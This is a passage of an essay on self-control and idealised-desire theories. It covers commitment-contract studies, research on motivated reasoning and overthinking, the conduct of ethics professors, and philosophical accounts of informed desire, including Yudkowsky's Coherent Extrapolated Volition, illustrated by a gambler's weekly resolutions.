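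These results suggest that some people know they have a problem and will pay to control it. But people may also accept such offers for worse reasons. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who chooses commitment?*, offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 paid only if they visited at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. A person who trusted themselves to go whenever it was worthwhile would have no reason to accept the condition. Yet 64% accepted it for 8 visits, 49% for 12 and 32% for 16.

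The researchers also offered opposite contracts, which paid $80 only if the person went to the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted these, and about half of the people who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. Nobody can be using both kinds of contract for self-control. Some people probably misjudged what the contracts were worth, or just liked saying yes.

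Carrera and colleagues estimate that the gym members' β was 0.55 on average but that the members believed it was 0.84, so they recognised only about a third of their bias. The researchers told some members how often they had been to the gym and warned them that members tended to overestimate this. Those members recognised about half of their bias, but they became less willing to sign a contract to go more often.

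This is less perverse than it sounds, because a person who learns that they skip the gym more than they thought also learns that they would be more likely to lose the $80. Even a contract that could never fail has a drawback, since it makes people go on days when they should stay at home. In an earlier version of the paper, Carrera and colleagues consider a simple case where the effort of a visit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and its later benefit is *b*. Without a contract, a person who believes that their β is 0.8 expects to go whenever the effort is below 0.8*b*. A binding promise adds all the days when the effort is higher, and the effort on those days averages (0.8*b* + 1)/2. The promise is worth making only if this average is less than *b*, which requires *b* to be above 0.83. So this person should not make the promise if the effort of a visit would exceed its benefit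 on more than about one day in six.

People randomly assigned to the 12-visit condition went 3.5 more times. But Carrera and colleagues estimate that those who chose the contracts were worse off by $8 to $19 on average, because many missed the target and lost the money.

In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) describes a similar outcome for savings. In an experiment with 913 low-income people in the Philippines, she tested an account with regular instalments that let clients choose both the plan and their own penalty for breaking it. Average savings rose a lot, but 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money. John thinks many of them knew they needed a penalty but chose one that was too small.

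The film example shows how this can happen. Suppose the woman's β is 1/2 but she believes it is 0.6. She expects the last film to count for 7.8 in week 3, against 8 for the film showing then, so she arranges to pay a fine worth 0.3 if she goes early. In week 3, the last film counts for only 6.5, so she goes early anyway and pays the fine. Her slightly greater foresight has left her slightly worse off than a naive person. With much more foresight, she would have chosen a larger fine.

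Bans with no penalty to pay avoid this problem. If the gambler asks his bank on Monday to block payments to bookmakers, and the block takes several days to remove, he isn't harmed by underestimating how much he will want to gamble on Friday. Foresight should help him here, because it gives him a reason to do the chore of filling in a form.

### Personal rules and their exceptions

People more often try to bind themselves with rules, such as never drinking alone. On Ainslie's account, a rule works because the person treats each choice as a test case for all the similar ones to come. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, argue instead that a lapse matters so much because people forget exactly how they felt when they gave in or held out, so they judge their willpower by what they did. After a lapse, they think less of their willpower and have less reason to make an effort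 next time.

Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose that a gambler thinks he is equally likely to be strong-willed, in which case he would bet on one Friday in ten, or weak-willed, in which case he would bet on half of them. If he bets this Friday, the chance that he is strong-willed falls to

0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 17%.

If he stays away, it rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 64%. But if he decides that anyone would have bet on a cup final, he learns nothing about himself from the bet and the figure stays at 50%. It also stays at 50% if he held out only because his bank blocked the payment. This fits another of Bénabou and Tirole's conclusions, that people who have lived under outside constraints have less self-control of their own. The block might therefore weaken his personal rule even while it keeps him from betting.

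The cup final is a problem for the rule because the gambler himself decides whether it counts as an exception. Some exceptions are reasonable, and a rule that never allowed any could become a compulsion. *Willpower and personal rules* mentions miserliness, workaholism and anorexia as possible results of too much rigidity. But once he sees on Friday afternoon that an exception would let him bet without losing trust in himself to keep the rule, he has a motive to find one.

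A cleverer person may think of more excuses to bet. If he thinks of one excuse each Friday and has a 5% chance of finding it convincing, he will bet on about 5% of Fridays. If he thinks of five, each with the same chance, he will bet on about 23%. If he is also better at seeing through excuses, so that each has only a 1% chance, the figure falls back to about 5%. The effect of greater ability therefore depends on whether it improves his inventing of excuses more than his checking of them. A better memory should help with the checking, because someone who remembers the last four cup finals will find it harder to call the fifth an exception.

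Excuses seem to affect behaviour. In "License to Sin" (2012), Jessie de Witt Huberts and colleagues led some students to believe that they had worked harder than others on a tedious task, though all had done the same amount. Those students then ate more snacks than the others. But the experiment doesn't show that cleverer people make more excuses, and I know of no study that has measured this directly in people trying to keep a resolution. The nearest evidence comes from research on how people argue about public questions.

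### Does reasoning correct or defend?

In "Everyday Reasoning and the Roots of Intelligence" (1991), the psychologist David Perkins and colleagues asked people to think through questions such as whether giving schools more money would improve teaching. People with higher IQs gave more reasons for their own side but no more for the other side. However, when the researchers pressed participants to look for objections, the participants found many more, so they had evidently been able to think of them before.

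Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in one's own favour. In "Natural Myside Bias Is Independent of Cognitive Ability" (2007), Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested whether cognitive ability reduces it. They had more than 1,400 students rate factual claims that touched on who they were, such as a claim about the harm done by second-hand smoke. Smokers and non-smokers rated that claim differently, and religious and non-religious students differed on a claim about religion. Across eight such comparisons, students with greater cognitive ability were hardly any less biased.

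In a later experiment, Stanovich and West told American students about a car that was much more likely than a typical one to kill people in other vehicles. About 78% thought the United States should ban the car when it was German, but only about 51% thought Germany should ban it when it was American. Again, cognitive ability made little difference to the bias. If these results carry over to personal decisions, greater ability neither removes the bias nor makes it worse.

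In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), the law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues made the stronger claim that people who are good with numbers are *more* biased about politics. They gave about 1,100 Americans made-up data in a table that was easy to misread. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example. Among cities that had introduced gun control, crime rose in 223 and fell in 75. Among the others, it rose in 107 and fell in 21. Crime therefore rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control (223/298, or 75%) than of the others (107/128, or 84%), but gun control looks harmful at first glance because 223 is larger than 107.

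Kahan and colleagues swapped the labels for half of the participants, so that the correct answer sometimes suited a person's politics and sometimes didn't. More numerate people were more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, but no more likely than anyone else when it didn't. As a result, the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed the most. Kahan suggested that more numerate people worked through the numbers only when the easy answer was unwelcome.

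The finding became famous, but it has mostly failed to replicate. One Australian study replicated it, several studies elsewhere did not, and a few had mixed results. Kahan and the psychologist Ellen Peters objected that the failures came from small or unrepresentative samples. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) addressed this objection with a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, twice the size of the original, and asked about five political topics.

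Their participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to give the correct answer when it suited their politics, but being more numerate helped people by almost the same amount whether they liked the answer or not. On gun control, the original topic, this bias was 19 points in the less numerate half and only 2 in the more numerate half. That is the reverse of Kahan's pattern, though the evidence for a difference between the two halves was weak. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* also found that more numerate people were better at telling two fictitious studies apart, but it could not settle whether numeracy changed how far people leaned towards their own opinions.

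Stagnaro and colleagues have better evidence than Kahan, whose result should no longer count as a reason to think ability makes people more biased in general. Perkins's result is harder to dismiss, but it concerns the number of arguments people produce, and a person who lists ten reasons for a view doesn't necessarily hold it more stubbornly than one who lists two.

The side a person is on when they start to reason also matters. On Monday, the gambler thinks he should stop, and a talent for one-sided argument would help him defend that resolution against friends who want him to come to the pub. By Friday evening he may have changed sides, and the same talent would then help him argue for the bet. Myside bias could therefore make a person's values more stable if they rarely change sides, but if they change sides often, it could make their excuses more persuasive.

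### The conduct of ethics professors

If skilled reasoning about values helps people live by them, professional ethicists should behave better than their colleagues, or at least more consistently with what they say. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in "The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors" (2014). They surveyed ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other fields at American universities about voting, giving to charity, eating meat and keeping in touch with their mothers, among other things. Where they could, they also checked what the professors did, for example by looking up voting records and sending emails that appeared to come from students.

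Ethicists behaved no better overall. The clearest gap between opinion and conduct was over meat. About 60% of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of ethicists had eaten it at their last evening meal, a rate not significantly different from that of the other groups.

One explanation is that ethicists are good at finding reasons why a rule doesn't apply to them in a particular case. But a person can also sincerely believe that something is wrong and still want it, and studying ethics might raise someone's standards without changing what they want. We also don't know how these people would have behaved in another career, and some may have taken up ethics because they find it hard to be good.

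Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries in 2019. Ethicists again behaved no better on most issues, but this time they reported eating less meat as well as disapproving of it more. An experiment with students gives better evidence that arguments can change conduct. In "Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?" (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer randomly assigned students in large philosophy classes to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Among the meals students bought on campus, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. The students may have been responding to a persuasive film and teacher as much as to the argument, and the study doesn't show how long the change lasted.

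Skill in moral reasoning doesn't seem to make people's judgements more stable either. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and others pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, which looks very much like choosing a principle to fit a verdict they had already given.

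### Thinking too much

Careful thought might also disturb preferences that were fine to begin with. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students tasted and rated five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who simply rated the jams had an average correlation of about 0.55 with those of an expert panel, compared with 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. In a second study, 243 students chose courses, and those who analysed their reasons or considered every feature of every course also made choices that agreed less with expert opinion.

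The usual explanation is that people write down reasons that are easy to put into words, such as a jam's texture, and then give those features too much weight. However, a student who disagrees with experts about jam has not necessarily made a mistake. In a better test, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) let students choose a poster to take home and phoned them a few weeks later. Those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters. Wilson and colleagues warn that attitude changes after introspection aren't always harmful, since the new attitude may be better informed. They expected the effect mainly when people know little about what they are judging.

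Two groups have studied consistency more directly. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, ran five experiments with between 32 and 93 students each. The students rated the same things twice, 40 to 50 minutes apart, after being told either to think hard about their reasons or to go with their first impression. When they rated Chinese characters on a 50-point scale, ratings changed by an average of 7.9 points among those who thought hard and 5.8 among the others. When they rated jellybeans, a third group that received no instructions was about as consistent as the first-impression group, which suggests that thinking hard reduced consistency. When they rated flats, thinking hard made the ratings less consistent if the description listed nine features, but not if it listed three.

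I don't find this very convincing. The students who "deliberated" spent 4.6 seconds on each character the first time, compared with 2.4 for the others, which is too little time for a considered judgement. The measure also favours anyone who rates everything near the middle of the scale. The statistical evidence is weak too. The *p*-values for the five main predictions were 0.05, 0.05, 0.028, 0.06 and 0.03. If the studies had been large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, about 70% of the *p*-values should have been below 0.025, but none was.

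Ap Dijksterhuis made a related claim, that people make better complex choices after being distracted for a few minutes than after thinking the choice over. In 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues tried to replicate this in a large study of 399 participants and found no advantage for distraction. Their analysis of earlier studies suggested that the positive results came mostly from small samples.

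The second group, Leonard Lee, On Amir and Dan Ariely, asked people to choose between pairs of products in "In Search of Homo Economicus" (2009). Across five experiments, people contradicted themselves less when the conditions encouraged them to rely on their feelings. These experiments tested coherence, whereas Nordgren and Dijksterhuis tested stability. The result fits reasonably well with the finding that Athenian students chose just as consistently while remembering a long number. But people may still regret consistent choices, such as always buying the most exciting gadget.

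These experiments tested the effect of telling people to think harder, not the effect of being able to think well, so they don't contradict the finding that more intelligent people choose slightly more consistently. At most they suggest that listing reasons is a poor way to judge things whose appeal is hard to describe. The gambler's case differs because he already knows what a bet feels like and can easily state his reasons for stopping, such as the size of his debt.

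### Could better reasoning catch the problem?

A defender of reason can reply that most of these are cases of people reasoning badly. Someone who counts only the arguments for their own side, or invents an exception to a rule because they want to place a bet, has made an error. Better reasoning could detect that error and may be the way to correct it.

There is some evidence for this. Perkins's participants could find objections once someone asked for them. In "Considering the Opposite" (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston told some people to be as fair as possible when judging evidence on the death penalty. They told others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result, and this reduced bias more. In "Overcoming ideology-consistent biases" (2025), Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues gave people a table like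 Kahan's about a politically charged topic. Explaining how to work out the answer reduced the bias only slightly, but printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially.

In each of these studies, though, someone else supplied the correction, and the hard part may be realising that one needs it. In 2012, West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich asked people how prone they and others were to various biases. Most thought they were less biased than other people, and those with greater cognitive ability were, if anything, slightly more likely to think so. A person who has just produced a clever argument for a bet may be less likely than others to suspect the argument. He would probably do better to decide in advance which excuses he will not accept, or to have a friend or an AI system ask him whether he would accept the same excuse from somebody else.

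The reply also doesn't cover the woman with the film ticket. She hasn't ignored evidence or made excuses, and her calculation is correct. Her problem is that each week she prefers that week's film, and she knows it. Thinking harder about the same four Saturdays won't get her the film worth 13, but it might lead her to look for a friend who will keep the ticket.

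## What would a person want if they knew more and thought better?

People who give in to a craving or invent an excuse have ordinary knowledge and limited time, so we can't infer from their mistakes what they would want if they had far more of both. Many philosophers think that what is good for a person depends on what they would want under those improved conditions. In 1874, the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's good is whatever he would desire now if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he could do.

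The case for this view starts with simple mistakes. In "Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV" (2012), a LessWrong post, Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author writing as crazy88 imagine someone who picks up a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. This person wants a drink, and will put the glass down on learning what is in it. Their values stay the same, but they now know better how to act on them. Similar mistakes could explain much of what is wrong with the gambler's choices. He underestimates the bookmaker's margin, forgets how he felt last Saturday and has never added up his losses. If he corrected these errors, he might act much more in line with his considered values. He might also welcome the correction, as participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment often changed a choice when they saw that it broke a rule they accepted.

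### Desires that survive the facts

The American philosopher Richard Brandt turned this idea into a test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). As Velleman (1988) describes it in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the person starts from the accepted science of the day, other evidence that anyone could check, and logic, then repeatedly and vividly pictures every fact that could change what they desire. Brandt called this "cognitive psychotherapy" and counted a desire as rational if the person would still have it afterwards. He wanted the process to be free of value judgements, so nobody may praise or scold the person during it.

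Brandt expected the process to work by undoing old associations. He thought people acquire some desires from false beliefs, from their parents' attitudes, from one atypical experience, or from going without something as a child. A man who grew up poor may hoard money long after he has plenty, and thinking often enough about his bank balance could weaken the urge. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* gives the example of a 20-year-old who knows that at 60 he will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but can't worry about something so far away. If he kept picturing it, he might lose his desire to start smoking.

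A craving might not fade, though. If Robinson and Berridge are right that cues can trigger "wanting" whatever a person believes about the reward, the gambler could picture his debts every night for a year and still want to bet on Friday. By Brandt's definition, that desire would be rational. His desire to be out of debt would also be rational and might outweigh it, but the test gives him no reason to favor either. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that Brandt confused conditioning with deliberation, and that his test separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational from irrational. The test may not do even that, because it would count a compulsive desire as healthy if the desire survived it.

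The test can also remove sensible desires. A woman who keeps picturing plane crashes may stop wanting to visit her sister abroad, although she has learned nothing new and the risk is tiny.

Velleman objected that there are many ways to present the same fact, and they can affect a person's desires differently. If the gambler loses £20 a week on average, he can think of it as the price of a few drinks, as £1,040 a year or as more than £10,000 over ten years. He can also picture his wife opening the bank statement. All are accurate, but some would put him off more than others. Brandt could ask him to go through every presentation, but he would still have to choose the order and how long to spend on each. Some desires would presumably fade however he looked at the facts, but there may be no answer to whether the others would survive.

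### An adviser who knows everything

Full knowledge also changes what a person needs. Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would not want to, because she would already know. The philosopher Peter Railton tried to avoid this problem in "Moral Realism" (1986), in a passage that *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes. He imagined a person, A, and A+, the same person with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings. We then ask A+ what he would want A to want, or to pursue, if he were in A's position, rather than what he wants for himself.

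Railton's example was a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk to settle his stomach. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

Asking for advice also changes the answer in the gambler's case. A fully informed version of him might be able to place one small bet and go home. But he would know that the real man can't, so he would tell him to avoid the pub and ask the bank to block his payments. The philosopher Michael Smith made a similar point in "Internal Reasons" (1995), using Watson's squash player. A perfectly rational loser would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. The actual player would hit his opponent if he got that close, so a rational adviser would tell him to smile and leave.

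An adviser can therefore treat a surviving craving as a fact to plan around, but knowing everything wouldn't make him want to. Suppose A+ understands everything about gambling and still loves it. Like Frankfurt's willing addict, he would tell A to carry on. If he were a wanton, with no preference about which desire A should act on, he would have no advice to give. His advice depends on what he wants A to want, a second-order desire that information alone doesn't supply.

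Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that there are also limits on what an adviser can recommend, because the adviser can't reasonably want someone to want a thing that it would be irrational for that person to want. So the adviser can recommend a new desire only if the person could rationally acquire it, which depends on what the adviser could reliably tell them. A+ may know that the gambler would be happiest collecting beetles. But if nothing A+ could say would give the gambler a reason to want that, then on Shemmer's view it isn't yet something he should want.

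Smith went further in *The Moral Problem* (1994), arguing that people have a reason to do whatever they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, which means knowing the relevant facts and deliberating well. Deliberating well includes making one's desires more coherent and unified by looking for general desires that would explain and justify the specific ones, and giving up those that don't fit. Smith argued that everyone who did this would end up with the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. He based this on what people mean by a reason. When two people disagree about whether there is a reason to keep a promise, they seem to be arguing about a single question rather than each describing their own psychology.

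If Smith is right, the gambler's craving doesn't gain authority merely by surviving in him. Smith treats it as part of the gambler's circumstances, and predicts that all fully rational people would agree on what someone with that craving should do. Nobody can check this prediction, and Smith accepted that without such agreement there would be no reasons of the kind he described. Coherence alone doesn't favour the desire to stop. The gambler could make his desires fit together by giving up betting, or by giving up his wish to be solvent and his concern for his wife. He seems more likely to give up betting, because the other desires support so much else in his life. A single man with few other interests might find it easier to drop his resolution to stop.

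### Fred and the two boxes

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had a more practical aim in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He wanted to say what goal people should give an AI far more intelligent than they are, given that they can't foresee everything they might regret asking for. His answer concerns humankind as a whole, but he introduces it with an example about one man, Fred.

Fred has to choose between box A and box B, only one of which contains a diamond. He wants the diamond and guesses that it is in A, so he asks for A, but it is in B. Someone who knows this and hands him A hasn't helped him, because he wanted A only for the diamond and would have asked for B if he had known the truth. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request his decision, and says that his "volition" is for box B. Working out what Fred would want is a small step here, so people would naturally say that he wants box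 B.

For harder questions, Yudkowsky asks what people would wish for if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Knowing more resolves the boxes example. To illustrate thinking faster, he imagines someone with an elaborate plan to reach a banana using ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, they would see and prefer a better plan that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. He counts thinking more intelligently as part of thinking faster. In both examples, the person keeps the same aim and finds a better way to achieve it.

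Yudkowsky illustrates the third condition with Fred, who decides to murder a man called Steve and says he has to stop Steve from hurting people. An AI examining Fred's mind finds that he really hates Steve and has invented the other reason. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes one day to become a being who hates nobody. This hope would grow stronger as he matured, even after he stopped believing in the myth it came from. The AI works out that, with less hatred, Fred would reject the murder and be horrified that he had planned it. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve isn't part of Fred's volition.

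Fred wishes he hated less, so the AI imagines him with less hatred, and his desire to kill Steve disappears. Greater knowledge and intelligence alone need not remove the desire. A better-informed Fred would learn that he was rationalising, but he could admit that he hates Steve and still want him dead. A cleverer Fred might use his intelligence to think of a better alibi. If Fred instead admired ruthless people and wished he could kill without remorse, making him more like the person he wished to be would remove his scruples and leave the hatred.

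Yudkowsky offers some protection against this by also asking what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", because people become kinder partly through contact with others. Fred's admiration for ruthless people might fade in good company, or as he learned more. But that would depend on Fred's psychology, and other people might keep such an ideal for life.

Addiction raises a related problem. In a comment on Muehlhauser and crazy88's post, Yudkowsky observed that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin a wonderful idea. He didn't want an AI to treat that powerful motive as a reason to give him the drug. He suggested that it should judge possible future experiences by his present values, without adopting the desires those experiences would produce. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, by contrast, compared ways of life by trusting the preference of people who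 had tried both, which would seem to include addicts. Yudkowsky's rule seems sensible for someone who has never taken heroin, but it is less help to a person who is already addicted, since their present desires include the craving. It also leaves open which desires count as a person's present values when those desires change during the week, as the gambler's do.

### Muddle, spread and distance

Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far an extrapolation can be trusted, though he called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

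Yudkowsky uses "muddle" to mean self-contradiction. His example is a person who wouldn't want a banana if they got one, but would complain if they didn't get one. A gambler is muddled if he regrets every bet he places and feels cheated of every bet he misses. Muddle is close to incoherence, but it covers reactions to outcomes as well as rankings of options.

Spread is unpredictability in a person's volition. For example, there might be a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow, and nobody can predict whether they will. Someone can have stable preferences today and still have a lot of spread, because small differences in what they learn next could lead them to very different conclusions.

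Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would agree as soon as they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would need a long education before the result seemed obvious, and at a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. Fred's choice of box is a short-distance case, and his rejection of the murder is a medium-distance one. Making someone much more intelligent usually increases the distance, so the person may have the least reason to accept the extrapolation that uses the most capability.

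Yudkowsky noted that taking account of a person's wish to be better can widen or narrow the spread. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the gambler would give up betting if the only change were that he knew more. But he is equally likely to choose to become a careful family man, who would never bet, or a professional poker player, who would bet every day. The chance that he would give up betting then falls to 50%. If he were instead evenly divided about betting, but everyone he might wish to become would give it up, the chance would rise from 50% to almost 100%. A wish to be better therefore makes a person more predictable only if they have a fairly settled idea of what "better" means.

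Yudkowsky wanted an AI to be more cautious as all three measures rose. For example, if humanity's distant future selves had an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can understand today, he would stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes but wouldn't fill their lives with cheesecake. If muddle and spread were too high, he thought an early system should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely.

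The word "coherent" in the proposal's name refers to agreement between people, not consistency within one person. A clear, strong wish shared by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one shared by 60%. Yudkowsky initially used rules like this to decide how much an AI should do on humanity's behalf. Before publishing, he decided these rules might not belong in the first version of the system, because its main task would be to find out what process people would want to replace it with.

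### Can anyone compare every life?

Brandt and Railton both rely on a person who fully understands the options, but such understanding may be impossible when the options are whole lives. Thirty yes-or-no decisions give more than a billion possible lives. *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) describes the ideal as a bird's-eye view that includes how each life would look to the person living it.

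Norlin's (1995) review of Rosati's paper describes two objections Rosati made to this ideal. The first is that the adviser's wishes may have no authority over the person being advised. To understand how much a tactless woman hurts her friends, her adviser must be able to feel what they feel. If the woman herself lacks that empathy, she may not care what the adviser wants for her, just as a person who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like it. The second objection is that such an adviser couldn't exist. To appreciate both a sympathetic life and a thoroughly insensitive one, the adviser would need a personality that changed to fit each, and would then have no fixed point of view from which to prefer one.

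The philosopher David Sobel gives a simpler example in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). Nobody could fully understand all of their possible first kisses, because after the first few they could no longer experience one as someone who had never kissed anyone.

An adviser might avoid this problem by living each life in turn, forgetting it before starting the next, and recovering all the memories at the end. In a 1994 paper, Sobel objected that remembering a life may be very unlike living it, and that the process might drive the adviser mad. He added that someone used to a perfect life might think an ordinary person would be better off dead.

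Muehlhauser and crazy88 reply that nobody has to live every life. They suggest simulating many versions of the person, developed in different ways, and having them vote and bargain, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Each version would still have lived only one life, so it could misjudge the others. Someone must also choose which versions to include. If most of a person's possible lives would drive them insane, most versions in a random selection would be insane.

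In his comment, Yudkowsky traced the "better off dead" problem to a known bias, people's tendency to feel losses 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains. An adviser who first turned such reactions into a consistent ranking of outcomes wouldn't see an ordinary life as a terrible loss. But the bias doesn't fully explain the problem. To someone whose own life is worth 100, a life worth 40 is a loss of 60, but death is a loss of 100 and should look even worse. To prefer death, the adviser would have to count the ordinary life as a loss but death as neutral.

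Other replies to Rosati are more modest. Norlin argues that Rosati shows only that an all-knowing adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible, and that we could instead ask what someone would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing. Beaulieu (1997) answers Rosati's worry about authority by counting a person's ideals among their motives. The tactless woman may then have a reason to listen if she would like to be kinder. This reply works only for people who already have a suitable ideal.

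These objections are serious for anyone who wants to rank every possible life. They matter much less for the gambler, who has bet for years and also knows what a weekend without betting is like. He can compare the two from experience, without having to survey every other way he might live.

### Why idealise at all?

The philosopher David Enoch questioned this whole approach in "Why Idealize?" (2005). In a passage Sobel quotes, he uses the comparison of a watch. People charge a watch's batteries because they want it to show the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to charge it. Similarly, if things are good for people because people want them, it is unclear why anyone should correct those wants first. Correcting them seems to assume that they should match something else. Enoch also thought it wasn't enough to say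 that informed desires give more plausible answers, because a theory needs some further reason to use them.

Sobel replies that there is something to get right: what the options would be like. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester would have them clean their palate between flavours and would vary the order. The tester can do this without any view about which flavour the person ought to prefer. Similarly, a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, wants a different marriage from the one she would get. Enoch was not persuaded, and titled his response *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

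Sobel's reply seems to justify giving people accurate information, but it doesn't justify removing a desire that survives that information. The gambler knows what it is like to bet, so his craving is as much "for its object" as any desire he has. His wish not to have the craving doesn't justify removing it either, for the reason Watson gave against Frankfurt. Sobel mentions in a footnote that Smith made a similar objection.

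Muehlhauser and crazy88 avoid Enoch's objection another way, by treating extrapolation as a method of finding out what is valuable to a person, not as a definition of it. Extrapolating then makes sense, as charging the watch does, but there must be an independent fact about what is valuable to the person, just as there is a correct time for the watch to show. Yudkowsky seems less sure that there is such a fact. He writes that all he can do is take the reply he would give if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wished to be, and "call it the right answer".

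### Which self has authority?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is sympathetic to these theories, but in *On the limits of idealized values* he argues that they leave much more to be decided than they seem to. One of his examples is Ernesto, who is trapped under a boulder and must cut off his own hand to survive. He can't face it, but if he could think dispassionately, he would want himself to do it. Ernesto isn't missing any facts, and picturing the cut more vividly would probably make it harder. The theory has to prefer his calm judgement, and Carlsmith points out that the facts don't establish that calm judgement is more trustworthy than emotional judgement. Watson also preferred calm judgement when he defined values by what a person says in a cool moment.

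Carlsmith then argues that the answer may be indeterminate. People who use a bliss machine might regularly conclude that time in it is the highest good. If being fully informed includes having used the machine, nobody can say whether it taught them something or made them addicts without already judging the machine. The order in which people learn things could also matter. Ten formative experiences can happen in more than 3.6 million orders, and some might lead to very different values.

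Carlsmith thinks it is circular to let people choose how to idealise themselves. If we go by their present wishes, we are left with the conflict we wanted to settle, since the gambler might choose to consult his calmest self on Monday and his boldest on Friday. If we go by what they would choose after idealisation, we need to know which idealisation to use. The improved person's approval of the result isn't enough either. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing, because it made them care about what they now think is the right thing.

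Carlsmith's last worry is that these theories make people too passive. They encourage a person to keep asking what a better self would choose, when at some point the person must choose. One of Carlsmith's friends was upset that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow such a self.

Defenders can hope that most reasonable ways of improving a person would lead to similar values. If not, they can accept some vagueness, and Carlsmith agrees that a good deal would still be settled. For example, hardly any plausible improved version of Carlsmith would devote his life to eating bricks. Similarly, nearly all of the gambler's informed selves might tell him not to lose more than he can afford, even if they disagreed about an occasional small bet. That would be enough to advise him on Friday, and he could take the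 advice without supposing that those selves have authority over him.

### What capability leaves undecided

The four theories differ in the role they give to knowledge and reasoning, and in which choice someone has to make before either can be used.

| Theory | What capability contributes | What someone must settle first | A craving that survives full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt | Weakens desires that fade when the person pictures the facts | How to present the facts | Counts as rational, though other desires may outweigh it |
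| Railton | Foresees how the actual person will behave | That the adviser's wishes for the person decide | Becomes something to plan around, unless the adviser approves of it |
| Smith | Finds conflicts and more general aims | That coherence can overrule a desire | Loses its authority if it doesn't fit or rational people would reject it |
| Yudkowsky | Corrects beliefs and finds better means | That the wish to be better can overrule a desire | Goes if the person wishes to be rid of it |

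Brandt relies most on capability to determine what a person would want, and his test is also the least able to deal with compulsion. Smith hopes that reasoning can determine nearly all of it, but that works only if rational people would agree. For Railton and Yudkowsky, suppose two gamblers have the same knowledge, intelligence and craving, but one hates his craving and the other is proud of it. Extrapolation could imply that the first should stop and the second should continue, entirely because of what each man wants to be like.

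Learning more could still change that wish. The first man might learn that he hates his craving only because of his upbringing, or the second that he loses more than he wins. Such a wish can also be dangerous. Someone with anorexia may wish never to feel hungry, and making them more the person they wish to be would take away their hunger. Before using a wish to decide which other desires to remove, an extrapolation would need to find out whether the person would still have it once they knew the facts.

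## Would reflection settle on one lasting set of values?

Asking whether a wish would survive reflection assumes that reflection eventually stops changing the person's mind. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium, which a person reaches by adjusting their particular judgements and general principles until the two agree. But one person might be able to reach several different equilibria, or might never reach any.

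### Adjusting judgements and principles

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described this method as it applies to logic in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). We trust a rule of inference because it gives results we accept, and we trust a particular inference because it follows a rule we accept. When the two clash, we give up whichever we are less willing to keep. John Rawls named the method "reflective equilibrium" and applied it to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

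Suppose the gambler believes that people may spend their own money however they like, but also that he was wrong to bet the rent. These views conflict. He could reconcile them by narrowing the principle to cover only what is left after the bills, or by deciding that he did nothing wrong because he had earned the money himself.

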